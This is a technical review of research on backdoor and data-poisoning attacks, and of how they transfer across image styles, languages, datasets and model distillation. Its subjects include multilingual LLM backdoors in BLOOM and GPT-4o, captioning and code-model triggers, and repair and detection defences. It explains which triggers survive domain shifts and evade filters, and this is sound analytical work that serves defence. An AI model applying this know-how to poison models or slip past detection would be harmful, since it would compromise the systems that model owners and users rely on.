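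Xu and colleagues also trained poisoned models further on clean data from another task, which changes the victim's data instead of the test. Nine of the twelve combinations stayed within 4 points of their starting ASR, and the other three lost more. The ASR of a backdoor learned from film reviews fell from 99.31% to 78.90% after training on hate-speech data, and that of one learned from tweets about emotions fell from 88.49% to 73.89% after training on film reviews. Xu and colleagues describe these results as showing no significant decrease. The exact losses are uncertain with three runs per result, but a fall of 20 points is a decrease by most standards. Their broader conclusion is better supported, since none of the twelve models came close to losing its backdoor.

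They add that attacks that alter the texts can't transfer in this way. That is plausible for triggers that depend on the content of each text, but it is too strong as a general claim. The rare-word triggers in the experiments on BERT had already transferred from one collection of texts to another, though within a single task.

### From one language to another

Translation changes almost every word of the input but keeps the meaning, so it is about the largest shift possible in text without changing the task. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the instruction data of one or two languages and tested the model in twelve. Most of their experiments use the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model. The training set had 5,000 examples per language, so poisoning a fifth of one language's examples affected 1.7% of the set and left the other eleven languages clean.

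The trigger was a short sentence, "I like this topic", which He and colleagues translated into each test language. This makes the test harder than one with a fixed string, because the letters of the trigger change together with everything around it. The model has to respond to what the sentence means. (They also ran a version with the English sentence in every language, which separates the two changes.)

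In the first experiment, the target output was a fixed line of abuse in English. Poisoning one language gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% in that language, but the backdoor transferred mainly among Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. When both Portuguese and Vietnamese were poisoned, the average ASR across the twelve languages was 71.3%.

That average combines very different results. It includes the two poisoned languages, and if both are near 100%, the other ten average about 66%. Five of those ten (English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese) were above 98%, so the remaining five average no more than about a third. A defender therefore needs the figure for each language, just as a tester of restyled images needs the figure for each style.

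The ASR also depended on the language of the target output. When the backdoor's task was to refuse the request with a plausible excuse in English, poisoning Spanish and Indonesian gave an ASR of over 80% in English, French, Portuguese, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. When the excuse had to be in the language of the request, only four unpoisoned languages (English, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese) exceeded 85%. The model can give a fixed English reply just by recognising the trigger, but to give an excuse in the user's language it must also produce the behaviour in a language with no poisoned training examples.

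He and colleagues found the weakest transfer to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, and attributed it to the absence of these languages from BLOOM's first stage of training. Russian fits this explanation poorly. Transfer to Russian was above 98% for the abusive line and above 80% for English refusals, and failed mainly when the model had to insert a brand name. Lack of exposure may explain part of the pattern, but it can't be the only cause.

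### Stronger transfer in GPT-4o

Attack success rates were higher for OpenAI's models. He et al. trained GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on poisoned French or Chinese data so that the backdoor would make them refuse in the user's language. For GPT-3.5-turbo with Chinese data, the success rate averaged 88.7% over the twelve languages, though it was low in Thai. For GPT-4o, it averaged 99.5% with French data and 99.7% with Chinese. He et al. conclude that better alignment between languages makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of transfer.

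The choice of model may explain why BLOOM and the OpenAI models gave different results, but their training also differed. BLOOM was trained on twelve languages, eleven of them clean, and 1.7% of all its examples were poisoned. The OpenAI models were trained on a single language with 20% of the examples poisoned, and had no clean examples in other languages from which to learn to ignore the trigger there. They had also already been instruction-tuned. To separate these causes, a tester could train BLOOM on one poisoned language alone, or train GPT-4o on the twelve-language mixture.

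The broadest test covered 26 output languages, and the average attack success rate for GPT-4o was 99%. The request and trigger stayed in the poisoned language, either French or Chinese, and only the language of the reply changed. The lowest rates were for Yoruba, at 95.7% and 88.7%. This shows that the refusal carries over to new output languages, but the model never had to recognise the trigger in a new language. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, conflates this test with the test of translated triggers when it describes poisoning in one language as activating the backdoor across dozens of languages. Recognition of a translated trigger has been shown in twelve languages.

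He and colleagues also tried two triggers that aren't added sentences: any mention of Obama and any request about sport. After poisoning in French, both had an ASR close to 100% across the languages they tested. The sports trigger is the subject of the request, so no string has to stay the same in translation. A defender who searches the training data for a repeated phrase wouldn't find one.

### A less consistent result for Llama and Gemma

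*Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) did not find consistent transfer between languages. It covers six languages, poisoning one at a time with three different amounts of poisoned data. For Llama-3.1-8B and one of its triggers, the paper concludes that a cross-lingual effect "was not clearly observed". For Gemma-7B, the strength of transfer varied considerably with the amount of poisoned data.

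The individual Llama results are patchy rather than uniformly negative. The table gives three of them, with the ASR in per cent.

| Poisoned language and amount | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Hindi | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, smallest amount | 2.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 | 29.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Hindi, smallest amount | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| English, larger amount | 69.0 | 14.0 | 45.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 36.2 |

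An untampered model scores below 0.3% in every language, so the 29.0% in Italian and the 45.4% in German come from the poisoning. Transfer didn't depend simply on how closely the languages are related, since the backdoor learned from Spanish reached Italian and German but not Portuguese, the closest of the three to Spanish. It wasn't symmetrical either, as poisoning Italian with the smallest amount gave only 5.8% in Spanish.

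In several cases the model barely learned the backdoor, so there was little to transfer. The model trained on poisoned Hindi data responded to the trigger in only 6.8% of Hindi inputs, so its low rates in other languages reflect poor learning. Accuracy on clean English inputs was also lower, at between 68.5% and 74.1% for the models with the least poison, compared with 86.2% for the untampered model. An owner who compared them with a clean model would probably notice the difference.

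The two studies used different models, triggers, target outputs and amounts of poison, so these results don't contradict the ones for GPT-4o. But they suggest that a backdoor learned in one language may not work in all the others. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be more exposed if transfer grows with a model's command of languages.

### When the language is the trigger

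In some attacks, the language itself activates the backdoor. The 2026 survey describes CL-Attack, which uses a text structure that combines several languages, and BadLingual, which uses a single language, such as German, as the only condition. A BadLingual model would behave normally in English but give the attacker's output whenever someone writes to it in German.

In BadLingual, the language of the request is the trigger, so success rates by language have to be read differently than in TuBA. When TuBA poisons French data, a high attack success rate (ASR) in German is a sign that the backdoor survived the change of language. If German is BadLingual's trigger, a high ASR in German and a low one in French mean the attack is working as designed, and translating a German request into French would switch it off. To find out how far the backdoor generalizes, the tester has to hold the language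 fixed and change something else, such as the task. Every untriggered control must be in another language, so a difference in behaviour can count as evidence of a backdoor only if clean scores in the two languages are comparable. According to the survey, an effective defence against such triggers remains an open problem.

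## Why some triggers survive a change of domain

Blended and BadNets both use random noise as a trigger, yet restyling the training images hardly affects one attack and almost disables the other. Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for such differences. The first is that a trigger survives a change of domain if its pattern is distinctive and doesn't depend on the attacker's data or on any particular model. The second is that the attack survives if the model relies more on the trigger than on the ordinary content of the input.

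Both explanations could be true, since a distinctive trigger may be the kind that wins such a competition. But the evidence for independence comes from the experiments with restyled images and reworded questions, while the evidence for competition comes mostly from those with rewritten answers, which left the test inputs unchanged.

### Independence and distinctiveness

Independence isn't enough for a trigger to survive, since BadNets and Blended both use static triggers but BadNets survives restyling less well. Independence doesn't seem necessary either. GCG finds its string of odd characters using a model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output, and it still survives both changes to the questions. In the supplement, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that GCG depends on a model, and attribute its survival to the rarity of its characters in the training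 data.

The explanation therefore depends mostly on distinctiveness, which the study does not measure. Most people would probably find an opaque square of noise more conspicuous than faint noise over the whole picture, but the faint noise is the trigger that survives. If a trigger counts as distinctive only because it survived, the explanation is circular.

A trigger's rarity can be measured, but it is a poor predictor of which text attacks work. TextBadNets' meaningless letter strings must be about as rare in ordinary questions as GCG's odd characters. Yet at a low poisoning rate on matched data, TextBadNets mostly failed and GCG almost always worked. AddSent, whose trigger phrase uses common words, fell in between. GCG always puts its characters at the end of the question, while TextBadNets inserts its strings at random positions, so a fixed position may help the model learn a trigger as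 much as rarity does.

Evidence from another kind of attack also supports rarity as an explanation. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in small sets of add-on weights for language models. One trigger refers to an RFC, a numbered document about internet standards. The model associated the backdoor with the "RFC" part alone, so it also responded to many related references. Another trigger without a single rare word produced a much narrower response, and its mean success levelled off at 0.79 instead of 1.00. The paper concludes that the wording of the trigger, not the base model alone, determines how the backdoor generalizes. But its experiment changes the trigger, not the domain of the surrounding text.

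### How much of the picture a trigger changes

For images, the 2024 version of the study by Liang and colleagues includes a measure of how much each trigger alters a picture, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here *L* is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and altered pictures. A lower PSNR means a larger change, and a drop of 3 decibels (dB) means the MSE has roughly doubled. The table compares PSNR with the ASR on COCO after each restyling. It includes two triggers that Liang and colleagues designed for that version: a translucent yellow oval at the centre of the picture and a shift of the whole picture's colours towards yellow.

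| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | ASR after Expressionism | ASR after Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 14.46 | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| BadNets | 20.30 | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| Colour shift | 20.51 | 81.56% | 58.78% |
| Yellow oval | 23.70 | 93.74% | 76.98% |
| LowFrequency | 26.36 | 51.48% | 1.00% |

The total amount a trigger changes the picture, measured in squared error, can't be what matters most for survival. The oval changes the picture less than half as much as the BadNets patch but survives far better. The colour shift changes it about as much as the patch does, yet has an ASR of 81.56%, compared with 7.68% for the patch. The amount of change could still explain why Blended survives better than BadNets, since Blended changes the picture almost four times as much.

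Both new triggers are yellow, and Liang and colleagues chose the oval partly because it suits the word "banana". The oval might therefore survive because it resembles the target output. The supplement's comparison of five target words provides some evidence against this, since the trigger worked equally well for "chair" and "weapon". That test probably used the oval, because its figures for "banana" are identical to the oval's earlier results on matched data. However, nobody appears to have repeated the restyling experiment with "chair" or "weapon", and resemblance might matter more when the backdoor is weaker.

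Coverage and position are also possible causes. OpenFlamingo's vision encoder usually takes a 224 × 224 picture and divides it into 256 square tiles, each 14 pixels wide. The BadNets patch is 16 pixels wide and, if added at that size, touches 4 to 9 tiles, while Blended's noise touches all 256. The patch also appears at a random place in each picture, so the model has to recognise it against different surroundings. The oval is larger than the patch and always in the same place.

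### A patch learned together with a style

The supplement's heat maps offer a closer look at why BadNets fails. Liang and colleagues made them with RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), a method that hides random parts of a picture many times and records how the model's output changes. With *N* random masks, the importance of a pixel *p* is

$$S(p)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(p)$$

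Here *x* is the picture, and $M_i(p)$ is 1 if mask *i* leaves pixel *p* visible and 0 otherwise. The model's score for the output in question is *f*, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the picture left visible. *S*(*p*) is therefore the average score over the masks that leave *p* visible. Suppose each mask hides half the picture, and the score for "banana" is 0.9 when the patch is visible and 0.1 when it isn't. A pixel in the patch then gets an importance of 0.9, and a pixel far from the patch gets about 0.5, because the patch is visible in half the masks that leave the distant pixel visible.

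The maps cover every combination of training and test data except training on original pictures and testing on restyled ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that the patch works when the training and test data match, but that the rest of the scene outweighs it when a model trained on restyled pictures is given a photograph.

This would make sense if the model had learned to respond to the patch and the style together. If every training picture is expressionist, the rules "mention a banana if there is a patch" and "mention a banana if there is a patch in an expressionist picture" give the same answers, so training errors can't favour either one. The rules differ only on pictures the model hasn't seen, such as ordinary photographs with the patch. Liang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model fails to "decouple image style from the trigger patch". BadNets' recovery when 2% of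 the training pictures are originals also fits this explanation, provided some of those originals carried the patch.

However, the maps don't establish that this happened, because a heat map shows only how much each part of a picture matters relative to the others. If the scores in the example were 0.009 and 0.001 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the map would have the same pattern, even though the model would hardly ever mention a banana.

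The supplement also doesn't specify which output the maps explain. If they explain the caption the model wrote, the map for a failed attack would highlight the scene because the caption describes the scene. The weak response to the patch would then be a result of the failure, not its cause. Mapping the word "banana" in every case and printing the scores beside the maps would avoid both problems.

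### Competition from the clean content

The same maps could support the other explanation, that ordinary content outweighs the trigger. A simple model of the choice between the two outputs is

$$z=aP+bPS-c$$

The model gives the target output if *z* is above 0. *P* is 1 if the patch is present and *S* is 1 if the picture is restyled; otherwise each is 0. The patch contributes *a* to *z* in any picture and a further *b* in a restyled one. *c* is the strength of the evidence for the correct caption.

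Suppose *a* = 0, *b* = 5 and *c* = 3. The score is 2 for a restyled picture with the patch and −3 for a photograph with the patch, so the backdoor works only on restyled pictures. Now suppose the style doesn't change the patch's effect, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0, but *c* is 3 for restyled pictures and 8 for photographs. The scores are again 2 and −3. The success rates are the same in both cases, although the model has tied the patch to the style in the first and gets stronger evidence from photographs in the second.

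Competition needs an extra assumption to explain BadNets. A model trained on original images mentions a banana for nearly all of the same photographs when they contain the patch, so a patch can overcome their content. If competition is the explanation, training on restyled images must have made the patch weaker or the photographs' content stronger. Stronger content seems unlikely, since models trained on restyled images caption clean photographs slightly worse than the reference model does.

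Liang and colleagues cite Blended as a trigger that wins the competition because its noise suppresses the content of the picture. This is plausible and would explain why faint noise across the whole picture works better than a conspicuous patch in one place. But they don't test Blended with noise that suppresses the picture less, or blur the picture around a BadNets patch to see whether that attack recovers.

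### Four attacks and their CLIP scores

The main quantitative evidence for competition comes from the experiment with rewritten answers. Liang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well images and texts match in samples with and without the trigger. According to the 2024 version, the analysis compares models tuned on the original answers with models tuned on rewritten ones. A positive total means similarity fell more for clean samples than for triggered ones. They interpret this as the model relying less on clean content.

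The totals are 94.15 for InputAware, 28.82 for DualKey, 15.75 for WaNet and −269.22 for StyleBkd. The three attacks with positive totals became more successful after the answers changed, and StyleBkd became less successful. If each total covers about 20,000 samples, as the plots' axes suggest, the average differences are small, about 0.005 for InputAware and 0.001 for DualKey and WaNet.

The agreement between totals and outcomes is weak evidence because it covers only four attacks. Only one attack had a negative total and only one got worse, and these would be the same attack by chance one time in four. Liang and colleagues also selected these cases for their extreme results, which makes a pattern easier to find than among all the attacks. The 2024 version used only InputAware, DualKey and WaNet, which all have positive totals, so StyleBkd is the only contrasting case. The four don't include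 Blended, the main example of the explanation.

Even a strong correlation between similarity and attack success across many attacks would leave the cause uncertain. A successful attack changes the caption, and a caption about a banana fits a picture of a ski slope worse than a caption about skiing does. If the similarity scores come from the models' captions, then attack success can change similarity, as well as the reverse. A third factor, such as longer training answers, could also change both.

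CLIP similarity only indirectly measures what a captioning model relies on. A better test would change what the model relies on without changing the trigger, for example by hiding the main object in each picture and measuring how much the ASR rises. The test would also need the same pictures without the trigger as a control, because hiding an object may itself make the model guess more often.

### MABA as a test of both explanations

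Both explanations apply to MABA, because its marks are fixed and conspicuous and cover the content that would otherwise compete with them. MABA\* marks both the image and the text, so Liang and colleagues compare it with DualKey. In the table, a slash separates their ASR-G scores for the two restyled training sets.

| Attack | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 | Published mean | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
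| BadNets | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
| DualKey | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| MABA\* | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |
| Blended | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The paper labels the scores before the slash Realism and those after it Expressionism, but these labels are probably swapped. The published means leave out the last BLIP-2 score in every row. Including it lowers MABA\*'s advantage over DualKey from 19.6 points to 18.2.

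MABA averages 0.80 on OpenFlamingo and Otter, compared with 0.16 for BadNets, but on BLIP-2 it averages only 0.24, compared with 0.48 for BadNets. OpenFlamingo and Otter share their main components, so the improvement is convincing for only one family of models. Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because fewer of its parameters can change. That can't be the whole reason, because Blended scores 0.98 on BLIP-2 in both domains. MABA's low score on BLIP-2 also suggests that conspicuous, independent marks in important places aren't enough for a trigger to survive.

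The 114.5% in the December 2024 draft and the 36.4% in the 2025 paper are the same rise in mean ASR-G, given as a relative gain in the draft and as a difference in percentage points in the paper. Including the missing score lowers the difference to 34.5 points but raises the relative gain to 129%, because it reduces BadNets' mean, the smaller of the two, by a larger proportion. The 86% increase in the June 2024 abstract apparently refers to a different result, the oval's lead over BadNets of 86 percentage points on COCO after Expressionism.

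Results for the plain oval of 2024 cast doubt on whether placement explains MABA's advantage over the BadNets patch. The oval sat at the centre of the picture, yet its mean ASR-G on OpenFlamingo, converted to the 2025 formula, was 0.98 after Expressionism and 0.83 after Realism. Both are higher than either of MABA's scores on that model. Each result comes from one training run, so this doesn't show that careful placement does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. MABA's marks also differ from the patch in colour, shape and coverage, any of which could account for the advantage.

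Some of the supplement's results for MABA may not come from MABA. At poisoning rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, MABA's clean scores on both test collections are identical to the 2024 scores for the oval, to two decimal places. MABA\*'s clean scores are identical to those for the colour shift, which had no text component. Separate training runs are unlikely to match this closely. The reported success rate of more than 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2% is therefore probably a result for the colour shift, which reached 99.98% on COCO, and is weak evidence about where to place a trigger.

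### Separating the possible causes

The easiest experiment, which needs no new training, is to test the BadNets models trained on restyled pictures on photographs blurred everywhere except the patch. In the numerical example, suppose blurring lowers *c* to 1. If the model has tied the patch to the style, the score becomes −1 and the attack still fails. If the content of photographs was outweighing the patch, the score becomes 4 and the attack works. Testing both the poisoned model and a clean model on blurred photographs without the patch would show whether blurring alone leads to "banana" predictions.

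To test coverage, the tester could spread the same noise over different areas while keeping the total change constant. The squared change is roughly proportional to the area covered multiplied by the square of the opacity:

| Share of the picture covered | Opacity | Share × opacity² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 4% | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The noise that covers the whole picture is the Blended trigger, and the opaque square is a larger version of the BadNets patch. If all three survive restyling equally, the total change matters more than coverage. If survival falls as the noise becomes more concentrated, coverage matters even when the total change is the same. The tester should first keep each trigger in a fixed position, then repeat the two smaller ones at random positions to measure the effect of position separately.

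*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a captioning backdoor at four trigger sizes in each of six positions and reports that the attack is robust in all 24 combinations. Testing every size in every position can show whether, for example, a small trigger fails only in the corners. A full design would also vary the style of the pictures, which this test does not do.

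The experiment would take 45 training runs, one for each combination of the three noise triggers, three training sets (original, Expressionism and Realism) and five random seeds. The tester should run each model on pictures in all three styles to separate failures of transfer from failures of learning. They could also measure how far each trigger moves a picture's embedding in each style, which would define "distinctive" independently of the attack's success. Feng and colleagues examine a similar account of unseen triggers, based on how closely their internal representations align.

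## When attacker, victim and defender hold different data

In the restyling experiments, the victim tunes a model on the attacker's images and then uses it on different images. Real attackers and victims may have even less data in common. An attacker may publish a finished model for people whose data they have never seen, or add poisoned files to a public collection that victims mix with their own files. A defender who wants to find or remove the backdoor may have neither the attacker's data nor the victim's.

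Three attack studies cover cases in which the attacker, victim and defender hold different data. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* presents VLOOD, which attacks vision-language models using only out-of-distribution data. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAB, an attack on models that process program code. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) attacks an image classifier that the victim uses to train a smaller one.

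All three studies report high success rates on the victim's data, but the rates aren't comparable. The studies cover different combinations of training and test data, and they introduce the victim's clean data at different times.

| Attack | Source of the poisoned examples | When the model trains on the victim's clean data | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLOOD | A different dataset from the test | Before the poisoning | Mismatched only |
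| STAB | One of three datasets | Together with the poison | Mismatched, plus a matched cell for each test set |
| BackWeak | CIFAR-10 | After the poisoning | Mismatched, plus the matched cell for the attacker's dataset |

### Captioning models poisoned with the wrong photographs

VLOOD starts from a model already tuned on the victim's dataset. The attacker trains it further on 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned image-text pairs from another dataset. The captioning tests go from COCO to Flickr8k (a smaller collection of captioned photographs), from COCO to Flickr30K, and from Flickr8k to COCO. The tests on questions about images go in both directions between OK-VQA and VQAv2.

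When the trigger is present, the model should write its usual caption with the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" inserted. ASR is the share of outputs that contain the phrase. It was 99.7% to 99.9% on the three captioning datasets, and 97.7% and 98.3% on the two question datasets.

These results fill the off-diagonal cells, $A_{os}$ and $A_{so}$. The paper has no matched ASR to compare them with, so the exact loss is unknown. But there was almost none, because even if the matched ASR were perfect, ASR-G would be at least 0.997 for captions and 0.977 for questions.

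The simple patch attack also transferred, with an ASR between 99.2% and 100% on the captioning datasets. A patch had reached only 7.68% on COCO when the model was trained on expressionist images. The two results don't conflict, because the experiments differ in at least three ways. In VLOOD's experiment, the datasets all consist of ordinary photographs, half of the attacker's examples carry the trigger instead of 5%, and the model had learned to caption the victim's photographs before the attack.

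The COCO results show that changing the dataset caused damage elsewhere. The Poisoning attack puts its patch at a random place in the picture, and AnyDoor puts one in each corner.

| Attack | ASR with the trigger | Same phrase without the trigger | Difference in points | Clean CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered model | – | – | – | 134.7 |
| BadNet | 99.2% | 32.8% | 66.4 | 120.4 |
| Poisoning | 91.5% | 69.4% | 22.1 | 116.0 |
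| AnyDoor | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8 | 120.5 |
| VLOOD | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8 | 135.1 |

A caption about a bad model with a backdoor would not correctly describe any photograph, so the background rate here can't come from correct descriptions, whereas with bananas it can. The model has learned to write the phrase whether or not the patch is present, and an owner would notice this within a few captions. The patch accounts for only 22 points of poisoning's 91.5% ASR, so the ASR overstates how well the attack transferred.

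On Flickr8k, the model backdoored with BadNet never produced the phrase without the trigger, but its clean CIDEr score fell from 113.5 to 50.0. It described pictures containing the trigger patch much better, scoring 109.6 when the inserted phrase was removed before scoring. The simpler triggers also survived the change of dataset, so VLOOD's advantage over those attacks is that it keeps clean performance close to that of the untampered model.

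### Nine pairs of code datasets

STAB's attacker prepares poisoned code with one dataset, and the victim trains on a mixture of 5% poisoned code and 95% clean code from their own dataset. Chang and colleagues use three collections of Python code, Py150, CodeSearchNet and PyTorrent, which gives nine pairs of attacker's and victim's data, including three where both use the same dataset. The victim's model either names a function or summarises what it does.

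STAB and an earlier attack, AFRAIDOOR, both use changed names inside the program as triggers, chosen separately for each piece of code. The table gives the ASR of STAB and then of AFRAIDOOR, in per cent, for the PLBART model on the function-naming task.

| Attacker's dataset | Victim uses Py150 | Victim uses CodeSearchNet | Victim uses PyTorrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 77.19 / 76.48 | 94.38 / 86.23 | 78.97 / 72.34 |
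| CodeSearchNet | 76.86 / 65.64 | 94.82 / 94.64 | 79.48 / 76.37 |
| PyTorrent | 76.62 / 63.31 | 94.46 / 91.30 | 79.83 / 79.51 |

(In the original table, the heading puts the victim's datasets in the columns and the caption puts them in the rows. The heading must be right, because the published averages over the attacker's datasets are averages of the columns.)

Each diagonal cell is the matched reference for the other cells in its column. The lowest ratio of a cell to its reference is 0.99 for STAB (78.97/79.83) and 0.83 for AFRAIDOOR (63.31/76.48). AFRAIDOOR works about as well as STAB when the attacker has the victim's dataset, so a matched test would have shown almost no difference between them.

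The victim's dataset has a much larger effect on STAB than the attacker's does. STAB's ASR varies by less than one point within each column, but by about 18 points between Py150 and CodeSearchNet. Comparing the 76.62% for a mismatched pair with the 94.82% for a matched pair in another column would therefore show a large loss not caused by transfer. The number of poisoned examples doesn't explain the gap between columns. PyTorrent has the largest training set, and so the most poisoned examples at a rate of 5%, but ASR there is close to that on Py150, which has the smallest.

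Chang and colleagues give STAB's average cross-dataset ASR as 80.1% and its lead over AFRAIDOOR as 12.4%. Neither figure matches their detailed results, which cover two models and two tasks. Over the 24 cross-dataset results, STAB averages 85.0% and AFRAIDOOR 77.5%, a lead of 7.5 points. On matched data, STAB averages 85.9% and AFRAIDOOR 85.2%. The mean of AFRAIDOOR's published averages is 80.1%, so someone may have confused the two attacks. However, 80.1% is also STAB's average for one combination of model, task and victim's dataset.

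The cross-dataset results don't correspond exactly to any of the four cells in the image comparison. At a mixing ratio of 100%, the expressionist training set contained no ordinary photographs, whereas 95% of the code victim's training set is their own clean data. The code victim's training set is closer to a mixture in which only the attacker's part carries triggers. A high ASR in the cross-dataset results is therefore some evidence that clean data from the victim's domain don't protect against a backdoor, at least when the attacker has optimised the triggers to transfer.

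However, the results don't include a control showing how a clean PLBART responds to the same renamed variables. Both attacks choose their triggers by optimising against a model the attacker has trained, and such triggers can mislead untampered models too, so it's unclear how much of the 77% or 94% comes from the poisoning.

Chang and colleagues also leave static triggers out of the cross-dataset comparison. They accept that fixed pieces of dead code (code that never runs) transfer well, but a filter called KillBadCode finds nearly all of them in the training data and reduces their ASR to zero. STAB kept an average ASR of 73.2% after the same filter. A trigger that survives a change of data may therefore be easy to remove from a training set, and ranking triggers by cross-dataset ASR alone would place it too high.

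### From a poisoned teacher to a student

In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In Wang and Zhao's study, the attacker publishes a poisoned teacher, and the victim uses it to train a student on clean images, which don't contain the trigger. The student can still acquire the backdoor, because poisoning also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean images.

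In most of the experiments, attacker and victim have separate halves of the same dataset. In a test with shifted data, the teacher is trained on CIFAR-10, and the victim trains and tests the student on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. With one type of distillation, the student's ASR was 99.57%, compared with 98.53% when the victim also used CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 is the original domain, this result is closest to $A_{os}$, the cell for poisoning on original images and testing on shifted ones, except that the student trains on clean images from the new domain before the test.

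CINIC-10 also contains the CIFAR-10 images, along with reduced images from the larger ImageNet collection. CIFAR-10 supplies two ninths of the total. Even if the trigger worked on every one of those images, an overall ASR of 99.57% would require a success rate *x* on the rest of

$$x=\frac{0.9957-2/9}{7/9}\approx 0.994$$

The overlap in the test set therefore can't explain the high ASR, but the overlap in the student's training set might. A few CIFAR-10 images there could be enough to transfer the backdoor, much as 2% of original images restored the BadNets attack on captioning models. Removing the CIFAR-10 images from the student's training set would test this.

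The teacher's clean accuracy was 64.58% on the new data, against 87.17% on CIFAR-10. Poisoning alone had lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3.5 points, so most of the further drop probably comes from the change of domain. A victim who checked the teacher first might well choose another teacher, which is a practical obstacle for the attacker that the student's ASR doesn't measure.

Wang and Zhao also tested the triggers on untampered models, and the results cast doubt on an older attack, ADBA, which they reimplemented because the original code isn't public. On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger made three untampered students give the target class for 95.3% to 96.4% of images. The rate was lower for each of the three corresponding students of the poisoned teacher, at 91.6% to 95.6%. ADBA's high ASR therefore doesn't show that a backdoor passed from teacher to student, because the trigger also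 misleads untampered models. BackWeak's trigger had an ASR below 5% on the untampered models.

The victim's training choices mattered more than the change of dataset. The student's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.49% when it relied mostly on the teacher's outputs, but 18.51% when it relied mostly on the correct labels. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the labels, at 90.11% instead of 88.07%. The attacker's choices also mattered. Two poisoned teachers had nearly identical ASRs, 100% and 99.87%, but their students had ASRs of 3.64% and 97.43%. Because testing the teacher can't show whether the student will have a backdoor, the victim has to test the student too.

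### Repair and detection with other people's data

A defender usually needs clean examples to remove a backdoor, and these too may come from the wrong domain. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this for text classifiers in *BeDKD*. Their main example is BERT trained on OLID, a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets, with 10% of the training set poisoned.

The method first looks for some of the poisoned texts. Wu and colleagues copy the poisoned model and train the copy on clean texts with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping its internal workings close to those of the original. The copy unlearns the ordinary task but mostly keeps the backdoor. If the copy and the original still make the same prediction for a training text, that text is probably poisoned. Finding a few dozen such texts is enough. Wu and colleagues then train the model to match its poisoned version's predictions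 on clean texts and to make different predictions on the suspected ones.

The cross-domain test replaced the clean tweets with texts from another dataset, HateSpeech, or with texts written by GPT-4o. The table gives averages over six attacks, all tested on OLID.

| Clean texts for the repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.34% | 82.12% |
| OLID | 1.35% | 83.47% |
| HateSpeech | 1.02% | 81.67% |
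| GPT-4o | 1.54% | 79.42% |

The source of the clean texts hardly affected the ASR, but clean accuracy was about 4 points lower with the GPT-4o texts than with OLID. Wu and colleagues suggest that the generated texts are too repetitive. Neither replacement is very far from OLID, since the poisoned models already classified 82.72% of the HateSpeech texts and 77.95% of the generated ones correctly.

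Poisoning and testing both use OLID in this experiment, so the backdoor doesn't change domain, and the success rates before and after the repair belong to a matched cell. The defender also still has the poisoned training set, which the method searches for triggered texts. The result is therefore encouraging for a victim who has kept the training data but has no trustworthy clean tweets. It doesn't extend to someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

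An ASR near 1% may be too low. The repaired models still get nearly a fifth of clean texts wrong, and some of those mistakes should give the target label. Yet with HateSpeech texts, the ASR for three of the six attacks was 0.16%. Perhaps nearly all the remaining mistakes give the opposite label. But the repair trains the model to move away from the target label when the trigger is present, so it may have overcorrected and turned the trigger into evidence for the opposite label, which an attacker could also exploit. Running the triggered texts through an untampered classifier would show what rate to expect, and the tester should count label changes in both directions.

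A backdoor detector such as ArcGen learns from a collection of clean and backdoored models, then classifies a model it hasn't seen. One test in the 2025 ArcGen paper uses a detector whose training models recognise entirely different classes from the model it inspects. This is harder than the repair experiment, where the defender's texts still suited the classifier's labels. The test measures whether detection transfers to new data, so a good result wouldn't show that the trigger works on that data.

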